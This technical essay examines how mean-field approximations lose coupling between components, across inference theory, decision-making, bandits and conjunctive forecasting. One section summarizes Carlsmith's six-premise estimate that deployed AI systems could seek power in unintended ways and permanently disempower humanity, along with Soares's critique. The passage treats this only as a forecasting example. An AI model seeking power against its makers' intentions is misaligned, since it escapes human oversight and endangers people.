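A condition that is much easier to check comes from Basak and Mukherjee (2015), in *Universality of the mean-field for the Potts model*. Their components can have any fixed number of values, and the ties are pairwise. They assume that the total influence on all the components grows no faster than n, and that

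$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 = o(n)$$

Therefore KL(q‖p) is also o(n). The sum of squares equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of A, so under the condition only a small fraction of the eigenvalues can be large. A few collective patterns then determine most of the influences.

This condition holds for ties of order 1/n but not for ties of order 1/√n. In a network with equal ties, scaled so that the total influence stays proportional to n, it holds whenever the average number of neighbours grows without limit, however slowly. It fails on a grid of fixed dimension, because each point has a fixed number of neighbours.

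Basak and Mukherjee give a limit but no rate. Jain, Koehler and Mossel (2018), in *The Mean-Field Approximation*, prove an explicit bound for yes/no components with pairwise ties, without any condition on the ties:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \le 200\, n^{2/3}\, \|J\|_F^{2/3}\, \log^{1/3}\!\big(n\|J\|_F + e\big)$$

Here J is A/2, and ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With ties of 0.4/n, this bound grows as n^(2/3) times a logarithmic factor, so the bound per village shrinks to zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, no bound that depends only on n and ‖J‖_F can be tighter in the worst case.

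The bound can be useless for a particular problem, though. For 1,000 villages with ties of 0.4/n, it allows a divergence of almost 12,000 nats, but the actual divergence is 0.055 nats. The bound falls below one nat per village only beyond about four million villages. The theorem describes how the error scales, but a learner with 68 rules can't use it to certify a belief.

Lacker, Mukherjee and Yeung obtain much tighter bounds for continuous quantities in *Mean field approximations via log-concavity* (2022). They assume that the posterior is *strongly log-concave*, which means that its log density curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as that of a bell curve with variance 1/κ, where κ > 0. Such a posterior has a single peak. They prove that the best product is unique and also strongly log-concave, and they bound its error using only the cross-derivatives of the log density,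 which measure how one component's influence changes with another. Terms that involve a single component therefore add nothing to the bound, however complicated they are.

For pairwise ties, the bound is of the same order as the sum of the squared ties, so it stays constant as n grows if the ties are of order 1/n. A bell-shaped posterior shows this is the right order. If each quantity has variance 1 given all the others, and the ties are 0.4/n, the divergence approaches 0.055 nats, the same limit as for the villages.

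### What a small error per component leaves out

These theorems all concern KL(q‖p), and most concern its size relative to n. That divergence can be small relative to n even when every marginal of q is wrong.

Suppose each tie between two villages is 1.5/n. The squares add up to about 2.25, so the condition on the sum of squares holds easily. But the villages now reinforce each other enough to create two clusters of likely hypotheses. In one, about 93 per cent of villages have the rule, and in the other about 7 per cent do. The two clusters are equally probable, so each village's true marginal is 0.5.

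The best product fits only one of the two clusters, so it gives either every village a probability of 0.93 or every village a probability of 0.07. Its divergence is about 0.75 nats regardless of the number of villages, and 0.69 of that (the logarithm of 2) comes from ignoring the other cluster. With 1,000 villages, the divergence is less than a thousandth of a nat per village, but every marginal is off by 0.43.

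This could not happen with the forward divergence. KL(p‖q) includes the error in every marginal, so if it is small per component, most of the marginals must be nearly right. A small KL(q‖p) per component does not guarantee this. The two divergences differ greatly in this example, since the forward divergence from p to the product of its true marginals, which equals the total correlation of p, is about 440 nats.

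Jain and colleagues show that the mean-field problem has no competing optima if the absolute strengths of the ties to each component add up to at most 1. If every sum is below 1, repeatedly updating all the probabilities converges quickly to the best product. For example, if no sum exceeds 0.4, each pass leaves at most 40% of the previous error. Without such a condition, even approximating the best achievable value can be computationally intractable, so proving that a good product exists doesn't guarantee that a learner can find it.

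A single optimum doesn't guarantee good marginals either. In the example of fines in 100 villages, all the fines depended on a shared regional level. Any two fines have a correlation of only 0.01 once the other 98 are known, and the squares of these very weak ties add up to about 1. But the 99 ties to each village add up to 0.999, almost the critical value, and the mean-field variances are only a tenth to a ninth of the true ones.

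If p is strongly log-concave and κ stays fixed as n grows, then by Talagrand's inequality a small KL(q‖p) per component implies small errors in most of the marginals. In the example of the fines, κ shrinks towards zero as villages are added, so this guarantee is lost.

A factored belief can assign inaccurate probabilities to statements about all the components together, even when its marginals are accurate and the total divergence is tiny. With ties of 0.4/n and 1,000 villages, the number of villages with the rule has a standard deviation of 20.4, but the product gives 15.8. The true probability that at least 540 villages have the rule is 2.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent under the product. The villages' tendency to agree is too small to notice in any one pair, but it adds up across all the pairs and widens the spread of the count.

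### Regression with many small effects

Suppose the newcomer has N observations of how many apples residents leave on a tree, and wants to know how n circumstances, such as an onlooker, a festival or rain, affect that number. The components are the n effects. Two effects are tied in the posterior to the extent that their circumstances coincide in the data. If the circumstances vary independently, they coincide only by chance, and the ties are of order 1/√N. The squared ties then sum to about n/N for each effect and about n²/N over all the effects. This total is o(n) if N grows faster than n.

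Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) study this problem for weak signals in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*. The data never determine any single effect precisely, so the prior continues to matter. In Wang and Blei's theorem, by contrast, the number of unknowns is fixed and the data determine them more and more precisely.

They assume that every effect has the same bounded prior, that the circumstances vary by similar amounts, and that the collective strength of the ties stays below a critical level. They also assume that the squared ties to any one effect add up to much less than 1/√n. KL(q‖p) is then o(n), by an earlier result of Mukherjee and Sen. When the circumstances vary independently, the assumptions hold if n is much smaller than N^(2/3). With a million observations, the number of effects must therefore be far below 10,000.

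Even when the divergence is o(n), the estimate of a particular effect may still be wrong. Lee and Deb (2026), in *Parametric Mean-Field Empirical Bayes in High-dimensional Linear Regression*, analyze this error for independently varying circumstances and a bounded prior. When n is much smaller than N^(2/3), each effect's mean-field distribution differs from its true marginal by an amount of order √(n/N) in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The errors in its mean and variance are of the same order. For 100 effects and 10,000 observations, √(n/N) is 0.1, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

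More data don't help if the ties stay the same, as with the overlapping effects of onlookers and festivals. *Variational predictive resampling* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of unknown means and correlated noise, the best product's divergence from the exact posterior doesn't vanish as observations accumulate.

Lee and colleagues also show that when circumstances vary independently, the best product gives the right variance for weighted sums of effects, as long as a few effects don't dominate the sum. This is an exception to mean-field's reputation for overconfidence. The chance ties have no consistent pattern, so they largely cancel in a sum.

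They don't cancel when the data have a pattern. Suppose the newcomer counts the apples left on each of n/2 trees on each of n/2 days, and each count depends on a tree effect plus a day effect. Lee and colleagues analyse a similar design, in which every tree effect has a tie of about −1/n to every day effect. The squares of these ties add up to a constant, and all their conditions hold if the noise is large enough. In the table, each effect is +1 or −1 with equal prior probability, the noise has variance 1, and the totals are divided by √n.

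| Quantity | True posterior variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| All tree effects plus all day effects | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| All tree effects minus all day effects | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Each count measures a tree effect plus a day effect, so the data determine the overall sum better than the split between trees and days. The product of marginals leaves this out, so its variance is too large for the sum and too small for the difference. Its variance is right for spread-out combinations in which the tree weights and the day weights each add up to zero.

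A learner can create a similar error by estimating the prior from the same data. Suppose the effects come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, the noise has variance 1, and the circumstances vary independently. The learner estimates the mean and then treats it as known. Any mistake in that estimate shifts every estimated effect in the same direction, so a 95 per cent interval for the average effect contains the true average only about 83 per cent of the time. Lee and Deb derive a wider interval that corrects this. Comparisons whose weights add up to zero need no correction, because the shared mistake cancels.

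The good results do not hold when the number of effects is a fixed fraction of the number of observations. The squared ties to each effect then no longer shrink, and Lee and colleagues point to examples in which mean-field gets even the average of all the effects wrong.

### Topics and networks

Some models give every observation its own hidden variable, so the number of components grows with the data. In *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a standard model of text, each document has its own mixture of topics, and each word comes from one topic in that mixture. The learner sees the words but not their topics. In *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions*, Zhong, Mukherjee and Sen (2025) treat the topics' vocabularies as known and ask how well a product approximates the posterior over the topic mixtures and the topic of each word.

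With D documents, K topics and n words in total, they prove that

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \le C\,\frac{DK}{n}\,\log\Big(\frac{n}{DK} + 2\Big)$$

The constant C depends only on an upper limit for the parameters of the Dirichlet prior on the mixtures. The bound holds for any text, even if the model is wrong. The error per word therefore vanishes if the documents are long compared with the number of topics.

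The total error still grows. For documents of equal length and topics with identical vocabularies, Zhong and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, with 1/5 in place of C, when DK/n is small enough. If that condition holds for 1,000 documents and ten topics, lengthening each document from 1,000 to 10,000 words lowers the bound on the error per word from 0.009 to 0.001 nats but raises the bound on the total error from about 9,200 to 13,800 nats.

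The divergence per word can be small even when the marginals are badly wrong. Suppose a document has 1,000 words and two topics with identical vocabularies, and the prior is symmetric between the topics. The words carry no information about which topic they came from, so the true probability that any word came from topic 1 is 0.5. But products that set this probability to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every word all have a divergence of about 3.2 nats, or 0.003 per word.

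Zhong and colleagues also analyse a network model in which a full product fails even by the lenient standard of error per component. In the *mixed-membership stochastic blockmodel*, each person has a mixture of roles. For every ordered pair of people, each draws a role from their own mixture, and the two roles determine the probability of a link.

For example, residents might act sometimes as growers and sometimes as cleaners. Two residents trade with probability 0.9 if their roles differ and 0.1 if they match. If both roles are equally common, observing a trade raises the probability of different roles from 0.5 to 0.9. But each resident's marginal probability of either role remains 0.5, so the product of marginals still gives different roles a probability of 0.5.

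This tie doesn't weaken as the network grows, because each pair of roles has its own observation. Zhong and colleagues consider a case with two roles, links that are more likely between different roles, and a link between every pair. They prove that the divergence of the best full product then grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of people.

The remedy is to store one joint distribution for the two roles in each pair and treat everything else as independent. This keeps the strong ties inside the components and leaves only weak ones between them. For n people and K roles, the divergence divided by n² is then at most of order (K/n) log(n/K + 2), which tends to zero if K grows more slowly than n. The learner stores K² probabilities for each pair instead of 2K.

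### Structure that isn't there

Mean-field can also find a pattern where none exists, unlike in the village example, where the cluster it picked was real. *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models* (Ghorbani, Javadi and Montanari, 2018) describes this in a model where the learner has to discover the topics from noisy data. For a range of signal strengths, the data contain no usable information about the true topics, so the right conclusion is that nothing distinguishes one topic from another. Mean-field still returns distinct topics, which are unrelated to the true ones, and its intervals contain the true values less often than they should.

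Zhong and colleagues regard this as consistent with their own results. They expect mean-field to work in that model if DK + KV is small compared with n, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The instability occurs when V grows in proportion to n.

The villages with random ties show how such a failure can arise. Let the ties be ±b/√n, and let mᵢ be the average value of xᵢ under the factored belief, so that mᵢ = 0 means a probability of 0.5. The mean-field solution satisfies

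$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,m_j\Big)$$

One solution is mᵢ = 0 for every village, which gives the correct marginals. But if some mᵢ shift slightly from 0, their neighbours' values shift too, and each round of updates multiplies the strongest collective pattern by about 2b. When b exceeds 0.5, the pattern grows and mean-field settles on nonzero values of mᵢ, although the true posterior has no corresponding clusters until b reaches 1.

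The missing piece is an echo. When village i leans towards having the rule, it shifts the belief about village j, and the shifted belief about j then counts as support for i. The physicists David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer published a correction in 1977, now known as the *TAP correction*, which subtracts this returning influence:

$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,m_j \;-\; m_i\sum_j A_{ij}^2\,(1 - m_j^2)\Big)$$

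The factor 1 − mⱼ² measures how easily village j can be swayed, and the tie is squared because the influence crosses it twice. With ties of order 1/n, the squared ties to a village add up to about 1/n, so the echo vanishes as n grows and ordinary mean-field is enough. With ties of order 1/√n, the echo stays the same size however many villages there are.

Near mᵢ = 0, the correction lowers the growth factor from 2b to 2b − b², which is below 1 for every b except 1 itself. For b = 0.8 the factor falls from 1.6 to 0.96, and the spurious opinions no longer grow out of nothing. The correction also adds a term to the ELBO:

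$$\tfrac12\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}^2\,(1 - m_i^2)(1 - m_j^2)$$

At mᵢ = 0 this is about nb²/4, or 0.04 nats per village when b = 0.4, which is exactly what the best product lost in the first table. But the corrected quantity is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence, so a learner can't assume that a higher value means a better belief.

The TAP correction suits components with many weak ties that follow no pattern. It doesn't fix the approximation for two strongly tied components such as A and B. When b exceeds 1, the village model requires Giorgio Parisi's more elaborate theory. For text, Zhong and colleagues expect the TAP correction to improve on mean-field when DK is comparable to the number of words. They also suspect that the number of nearly optimal products then grows exponentially with the number of words. If so, the learner's conclusions could depend on where the search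 started.

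## What the error costs when acting or judging a conjunction

Losing the coupling between components costs a learner nothing unless its decisions or forecasts depend on that coupling, and many don't. Suppose the payoff u of an action a is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one component:

$$u(a,h) = \sum_i u_i(a, h_i)$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected payoff is

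$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(a,h)] = \sum_i \sum_{h_i} p_i(h_i)\,u_i(a,h_i)$$

This contains only the marginals pᵢ. A learner who stores the true marginals therefore ranks every action correctly, however strong the coupling.

For example, suppose that after one sighting of E the newcomer considers taking the last apple from a neighbour's tree, which would break both rules if both hold. The group charges a fine of 1 for each broken rule. The exact belief gives an expected fine of 0.742 × 1 + 0.093 × 2, or 0.93. The product of marginals gives 0.497 × 1 + 0.215 × 2, which is also 0.93. But the marginals must be right. The single-component update gives each rule a probability of 0.692, so its expected fine is 1.38.

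*Safe Probability* (2016) makes the general point that a simplified distribution can be safe for some predictions and terrible for others. Such a distribution does no harm if the decision-maker uses it only for the safe predictions.

### Payoffs that depend on combinations

Other ways of punishing the same act give different results.

| Penalty for taking the apple | Expected cost, exact belief | Expected cost, product of marginals |
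|---|---|---|
| 1 for each broken rule | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 in total if any rule is broken | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 5 if both rules are broken, otherwise nothing | 0.46 | 1.08 |

Suppose the apple is worth 0.8 to a newcomer with the factored belief. Under the flat fine, the newcomer takes the apple when they should leave it, and loses 0.04 on average. Under the heavy penalty for a double offence, they leave it when they should take it, and forgo 0.34.

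Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, limit how large such losses can be. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a learner who picks the best action according to q instead of p loses at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

They prove this for predictions of future outcomes, but the argument also works for beliefs about components. For the product of marginals after one sighting of E, the divergence is 0.13 nats, so the bound on the loss is about half the range of payoffs. The actual loss in the example, 0.34, is only 7 per cent of its range. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 1 per cent of the range, the total correlation would have to be below 0.00005 nats, so the bound guarantees a small loss only when there is almost no coupling.

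Wen and colleagues also give an example in which the coupling is easy to overlook. A service recommends two of four films to a user and succeeds if the user likes at least one of the two. The user is equally likely to be either of two types.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that type 1 likes it | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Probability that type 2 likes it | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
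| Marginal probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The service would recommend films 3 and 4 if it went by the marginals, and there would be a 13 per cent chance that the user liked neither. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to include one that the user likes. The user's reactions to the four films are independent once the type is known, so they are dependent only because the type is unknown.

### Choosing what to test next

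Additive payoffs protect the learner only if it decides immediately. If it can gather information first, the coupling between components matters even when the payoff depends on only one of them.

Suppose the newcomer wants to pick plums from a neighbour's full tree, and the decision depends only on B. Picking gains 1 if B is false and loses 1 if B is true. After one sighting of E, B has probability 0.464, so the expected gain from picking is 0.536 − 0.464, or about 0.07.

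The newcomer could first ask a resident whether A holds. If it does, the exact probability of B falls to 0.2, and picking the plums is worth 0.6. If it doesn't, the probability of B rises to 0.692, and the newcomer should leave the plums alone. Asking first is therefore worth 0.464 × 0.6, or about 0.28, which is 0.21 more than deciding without asking.

A newcomer with the factored belief expects the probability of B to stay at 0.464 whatever the answer, so they see no value in the question for this decision. They do see the value of asking about B directly, because that value depends only on B's marginal.

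| | Exact belief | Factored belief |
|---|---|---|
| Value of asking about A | 0.21 | 0 |
| Value of asking about B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If asking about A lowers the payoff by 0.1 and asking about B lowers it by 0.4, the exact learner asks about A and expects a net payoff of 0.18. The factored learner asks about B and expects 0.14. If asking about B were impossible, the factored learner would ask nothing and expect 0.07.

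*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the *value of prediction* as the reduction in expected loss when a decision-maker who has observed X uses it to predict Y, compared with treating Y as independent of X. This value is never negative if the joint distribution is correct. With A as X and B as Y, it is the 0.21 in the table, which the factored learner misses. They would lose the same amount even if someone told them about A, because they would pick the plums either way.

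The same is true if the learner chooses tests by how much they reduce uncertainty. Learning A reduces the entropy of B by an expected 0.13 nats, which is their total correlation, but under any factored belief the expected reduction is zero.

### When actions determine the evidence

A learner who acts repeatedly faces this problem each time. The standard model is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, at each step and sees only that arm's reward.

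In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, K − 1 arms are known to pay out half the time. The last arm either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the last arm once and keep pulling it only if it pays. But every arm has a marginal probability of 0.5 of paying next time, so a learner who predicts only single outcomes can't tell which arm is worth testing and needs on the order of K steps to find it. A learner who predicts two pulls of the same arm can tell the difference, because two payouts in a row have probability 0.5 for the last arm and 0.25 for each of the others.

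*Thompson sampling* is a common way to explore. At each step the learner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. Some of the agents in the norm experiments did much the same when they drew a set of norms and obeyed it. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that if the learner instead draws from an approximation q that always stays within a fixed divergence ε of the true posterior p, regret can grow linearly, meaning that the learner keeps losing a constant amount per step. How this happens depends on the direction of the divergence.

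Even a small forward divergence, KL(p‖q), allows too much exploration. With two arms, q can move probability from "arm 1 is better" to "arm 2 is better" at every step, even after the evidence has shown that arm 1 is better. A divergence of ε then lets the learner choose arm 2 with probability at least 1 − e^(−ε) at each step. For ε = 0.1, that is 9.5 per cent of choices, however long the learner continues.

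A learner can explore too little even when the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is small. For example, q can be the posterior conditional on arm 2 being better, so the learner never tries arm 1. The divergence is then −log P(arm 2 is better), which has the same form as the divergence of the mean-field approximation that kept only one explanation of E. If rewards from arm 2 carry no information about which arm is better, this probability never changes. At even odds, the divergence stays at 0.69 nats, and if arm 1 is better, the learner pulls the wrong arm forever.

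Choosing an arm at random now and then fixes the second failure. The rate of random choices can fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough that the learner keeps trying every arm indefinitely. The true posterior then concentrates on the best arm, and q must do the same because KL(q‖p) heavily penalises any probability q puts on the others. Phan and colleagues show that the regret per step then goes to zero even if ε is large. Random choices don't fix the first failure, because KL(p‖q) barely penalises q for putting 10 per cent on something that p rules out.

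These are worst cases, built to show that a small divergence doesn't guarantee low regret by itself. Phan and colleagues stress that low regret is still possible. Their simulations are a better guide to how an ordinary factored belief behaves. They generated 50 arms with correlated average rewards, ran 3,000 steps, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean-field learner calculated the exact posterior after every step but drew its sample from the best-fitting product distribution. Its regret fell when it also chose a random arm with probability 50/t at step t.

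Phan and colleagues then tested the choice of arms separately from the collection of data. Mean-field chose much better when exact Thompson sampling had collected the data, while exact sampling did about as badly as mean-field when mean-field had collected it. So most of mean-field's poor performance came from the data it never observed.

The design makes the mean-field belief extremely overconfident. Each arm's average reward has a prior variance of about 0.33, but the arms are so closely related that knowing the average rewards of 49 nearly determines that of the last. Mean-field starts each arm with the variance that would remain if the others were known, which is roughly 0.002.

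Using the true marginals can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the learner's estimates for two arms differ by 0.5, and under the posterior the arms' values each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Exact Thompson sampling picks the arm with the lower estimate 13 per cent of the time. Sampling from the product of marginals picks it 36 per cent of the time, because it treats uncertainty that the two arms share as uncertainty about which is better.

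### How much of the joint belief a learner needs

Wen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for learners that predict well jointly. Their version of Thompson sampling first imagines τ outcomes for every arm and then chooses an arm on that basis. If the divergence between the exact and the imagined joint predictions never exceeds ε, then after T steps, for arms that either pay 1 or nothing,

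$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K} + \Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\Big)T$$

The first term is the usual bound for exact Thompson sampling, and its contribution per step goes to zero over time. The other two terms' contributions don't, unless τ grows and ε shrinks. With ε = 0.005, the last term allows a loss of 0.1 per step indefinitely. Phan and colleagues' over-exploring example suggests that a term of this kind can't be eliminated entirely.

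They also prove that coupling matters to a learner judged only on single predictions. Suppose the learner updates a stored belief after each observation and can't return to old data. To keep its total prediction error within ε nats, it has to retain all but at most ε nats of the information in the data about the *joint* distribution of all future outcomes. Projection violates this requirement, which is why it left A at 0.464 instead of 0.256 when the newcomer saw E before the full tree.

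It is less clear how much this matters for the neural networks in common use. Wen and colleagues quote a paper by Wang and others from the same year, which found that joint scores "provide little new information beyond marginal likelihoods" in practice. On synthetic problems, however, *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that methods about equally good at predicting single outcomes differed clearly when predicting ten at once. The answer presumably depends on how closely related the predicted outcomes are.

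### The probability that everything happens

A factored belief is most likely to be wrong about the probability of a *conjunction*, the claim that several things are all true. Suppose a project has to pass five stages, each with probability 0.8. If the stages are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328.

Now suppose that the stages share an unknown, such as the competence of the team. With a good team each stage has probability 0.95, with a poor team 0.65, and the two kinds of team are equally likely. Each stage still has a marginal probability of 0.8, but the project succeeds with probability

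$$\tfrac12(0.95^5 + 0.65^5) = 0.445$$

| Stages | Independent | Shared unknown | Range allowed by the marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.445 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.306 | 0 to 0.8 |

With five or more stages, each with a marginal probability of 0.8, the marginals show only that the probability of passing every stage is at most 0.8. It is 0.8 if the stages all pass or fail together. With five stages, it is zero if exactly one always fails and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Stages that compete for the same budget are negatively coupled, so multiplying their marginals overestimates the probability of passing them all, as it does for A and B after E. The expected number of the five stages that the project passes is 4 in every case, because it is the sum of the marginals.

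The same arithmetic applies in court. Schwartz and Sober's *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* describes a negligence claim with three elements: breach of duty, causation and damages. If the elements are independent, a plaintiff who proves each to a probability of 0.6 has proved the whole claim only to 0.216. Without that assumption, the three marginals allow any probability from 0 to 0.6 for the whole claim, so a plaintiff who meets the standard on every element may or may not have a claim that is more likely true than false.

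### The dispute over multiplied stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplied together, these give a chance of roughly 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction market prices implied about 75 per cent.

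Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this pattern the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". He attributed it to three mistakes. Forecasters multiply the stages' current probabilities, when they should use the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

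A shared unknown could account for the gap in Trump's case. If he was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 0.87 chance of passing each stage or a weak one with a 0.13 chance, each stage has a marginal probability of 0.5, as in Silver's list. But the chance of passing all six is 22 per cent, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two is 76 per cent. Neither this example nor one surprising result proves that 2 per cent was wrong in August, and the wiki article acknowledges that a low figure may have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was keeping the late stages at 50 per cent even on the assumption that Trump had passed the early ones.

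The defence of the method is that multiplication itself is sound. For any four events,

$$P(A,B,C,D) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A,B)\,P(D \mid A,B,C)$$

This *chain rule* is exact and doesn't assume independence. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, joked that the belief that this equation is false deserves the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". For the five-stage project, the correct factors rise as each success makes a good team more likely:

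| Stage | Probability, given that all earlier stages succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 0.854 |
| 4 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 0.896 |

Their product is 0.445, the right answer.

Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people after death to revive them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company fails given that society survives. He also defended the method in general, arguing that it makes forecasters think through the steps and that businesses use it successfully to predict what share of visitors will become customers.

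The business example is weaker support than it looks. A company measures the rate at each step only among people who reached that step, so its figures are correct conditional probabilities and nobody has to imagine the earlier steps succeeding. A forecaster of a single future event has no such data and must imagine those successes. Kaufman concedes that it is "really hard" to imagine several of them and fully account for what they would imply.

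### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows how the dispute goes when the forecaster does use conditional probabilities. It estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways their makers didn't intend. The estimate uses a series of premises, and the probability of each assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

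| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
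| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Carlsmith warns in the report that people may not update enough on earlier premises, that adding premises tends to lower the estimate, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. As a check, Carlsmith gave a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, whose product is also about 5 per cent. This agreement is limited reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately made the versions consistent.

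Nate Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. Soares's own estimates for the three premises were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, or 77 per cent overall, while his quick estimates for the six premises multiplied to 69 per cent. Using six premises instead of three thus lowered his answer by eight points, as the argument predicts, but the much larger gap between Soares and Carlsmith comes from disagreement about AI.

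Soares also suggested listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying probabilities of 50 per cent for enough time, 75 per cent for an easy technical problem and 60 per cent for a competent research community would give only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three. Carlsmith does accept that some claims really are conjunctive, and that a good argument for one has as many steps as the claim does. If a hidden factor drives several steps, the forecaster should make it a separate premise, such as "Trump is a really effective campaigner", and also account for the cases where it is false. For the five-stage project, the forecaster would multiply the stage probabilities separately for good and poor teams, then average the results.

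### Errors that survive conditioning

Writing "given the earlier stages" next to a number doesn't make it a correct conditional probability. A forecaster who adds those words but puts 0.8 at every stage still gets 0.328 for the whole project. The two sets of figures for Carlsmith's three premises show how large the necessary adjustment can be, for example for a reader who thinks Carlsmith and Soares are equally likely to be right.

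| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Simple average | Correct conditional for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.785 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

If the first two premises come true, the reader should think that Soares was probably right and give the third premise 0.785. A reader who averages the two opinions premise by premise gets 0.28 for the conjunction instead of 0.41. In Carlsmith's own sensitivity tests, combining low and high estimates gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. Sampling each premise from a range narrowed the spread, but Carlsmith notes that this also missed some of the correlations.

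Reluctance to give extreme probabilities also remains a source of error. In the dialogue's example, a claim with a true probability of 0.9 is split into 24 parts. The parts' probabilities need to average about 0.996, but a cautious forecaster might give each one 0.95, which makes the whole 0.29. Small errors in the same direction compound too. If each of six conditionals is 10 per cent too low, their product is only 53 per cent of the correct value.

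Even if all the probabilities in a chain are correct, their product is the probability of only one route to the outcome. The outcome is at least that likely, and how much more likely depends on how many other routes there are. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for those routes, while Soares thinks they matter more.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite risk, which comes from adding routes to an outcome. Suppose a forecaster lists ten routes and gives each a probability of 0.05. The chance that at least one of them happens is 0.5 if they exclude each other, 0.40 if they are independent, and only 0.05 if the same event decides all of them. A long list can therefore make an outcome look too likely when the forecaster ignores how the routes depend on each other, and the same mistake can make an outcome that requires a long chain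 of steps look too unlikely.

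## Do people judge the parts of a hypothesis separately?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with tasks in which people work out which variables cause which. Each possible arrow between two variables is a component, and a complete diagram of arrows is a joint hypothesis. Three variables allow 25 diagrams without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281, so with more than a few variables nobody could consider every diagram.

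### One causal link at a time

Fernbach and Sloman's *Causal learning with local computations* (2009) proposed that people use the cues on each trial to update a single causal diagram, judging each link without regard to the rest. In three experiments, participants drew systematic conclusions from very little data, added unnecessary links, and reached different conclusions depending on the order of the data. A model of these local judgments fitted their answers better than a Bayesian model that compared whole diagrams, but only when participants had no training beforehand. Training reduced the errors, which suggests that a fixed limit on what people can represent doesn't cause them.

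The unneeded links typically appear in chains. Suppose x causes y and y causes z. Each component comes on by itself with probability 0.1, and each active cause turns on its effect with probability 0.9. Someone switches x on, and y and z both come on. If x and z were the only components, seeing z come on would multiply the odds of a link from x to z by 0.91/0.1, or 9.1. But someone who knows that y causes z should expect z to come on with probability 0.91 without that link and 0.991 with it, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.09. The local judgment counts z coming on as full evidence for the link from x, even though y already explains it, just as the single-component update does with A and B. To test the link properly, the learner has to switch x on while holding y off.

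The same tendency appears with quantities that change continuously. In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020) had people move sliders on a screen and work out which sliders influenced which others. A model that considers one pair of sliders at a time best explained both their successes and their errors. *The Paradox of Time in Dynamic Causal Systems* uses a similar task with 729 possible diagrams. It describes this model as identical to the exact one except that it judges pairs separately, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that difference.

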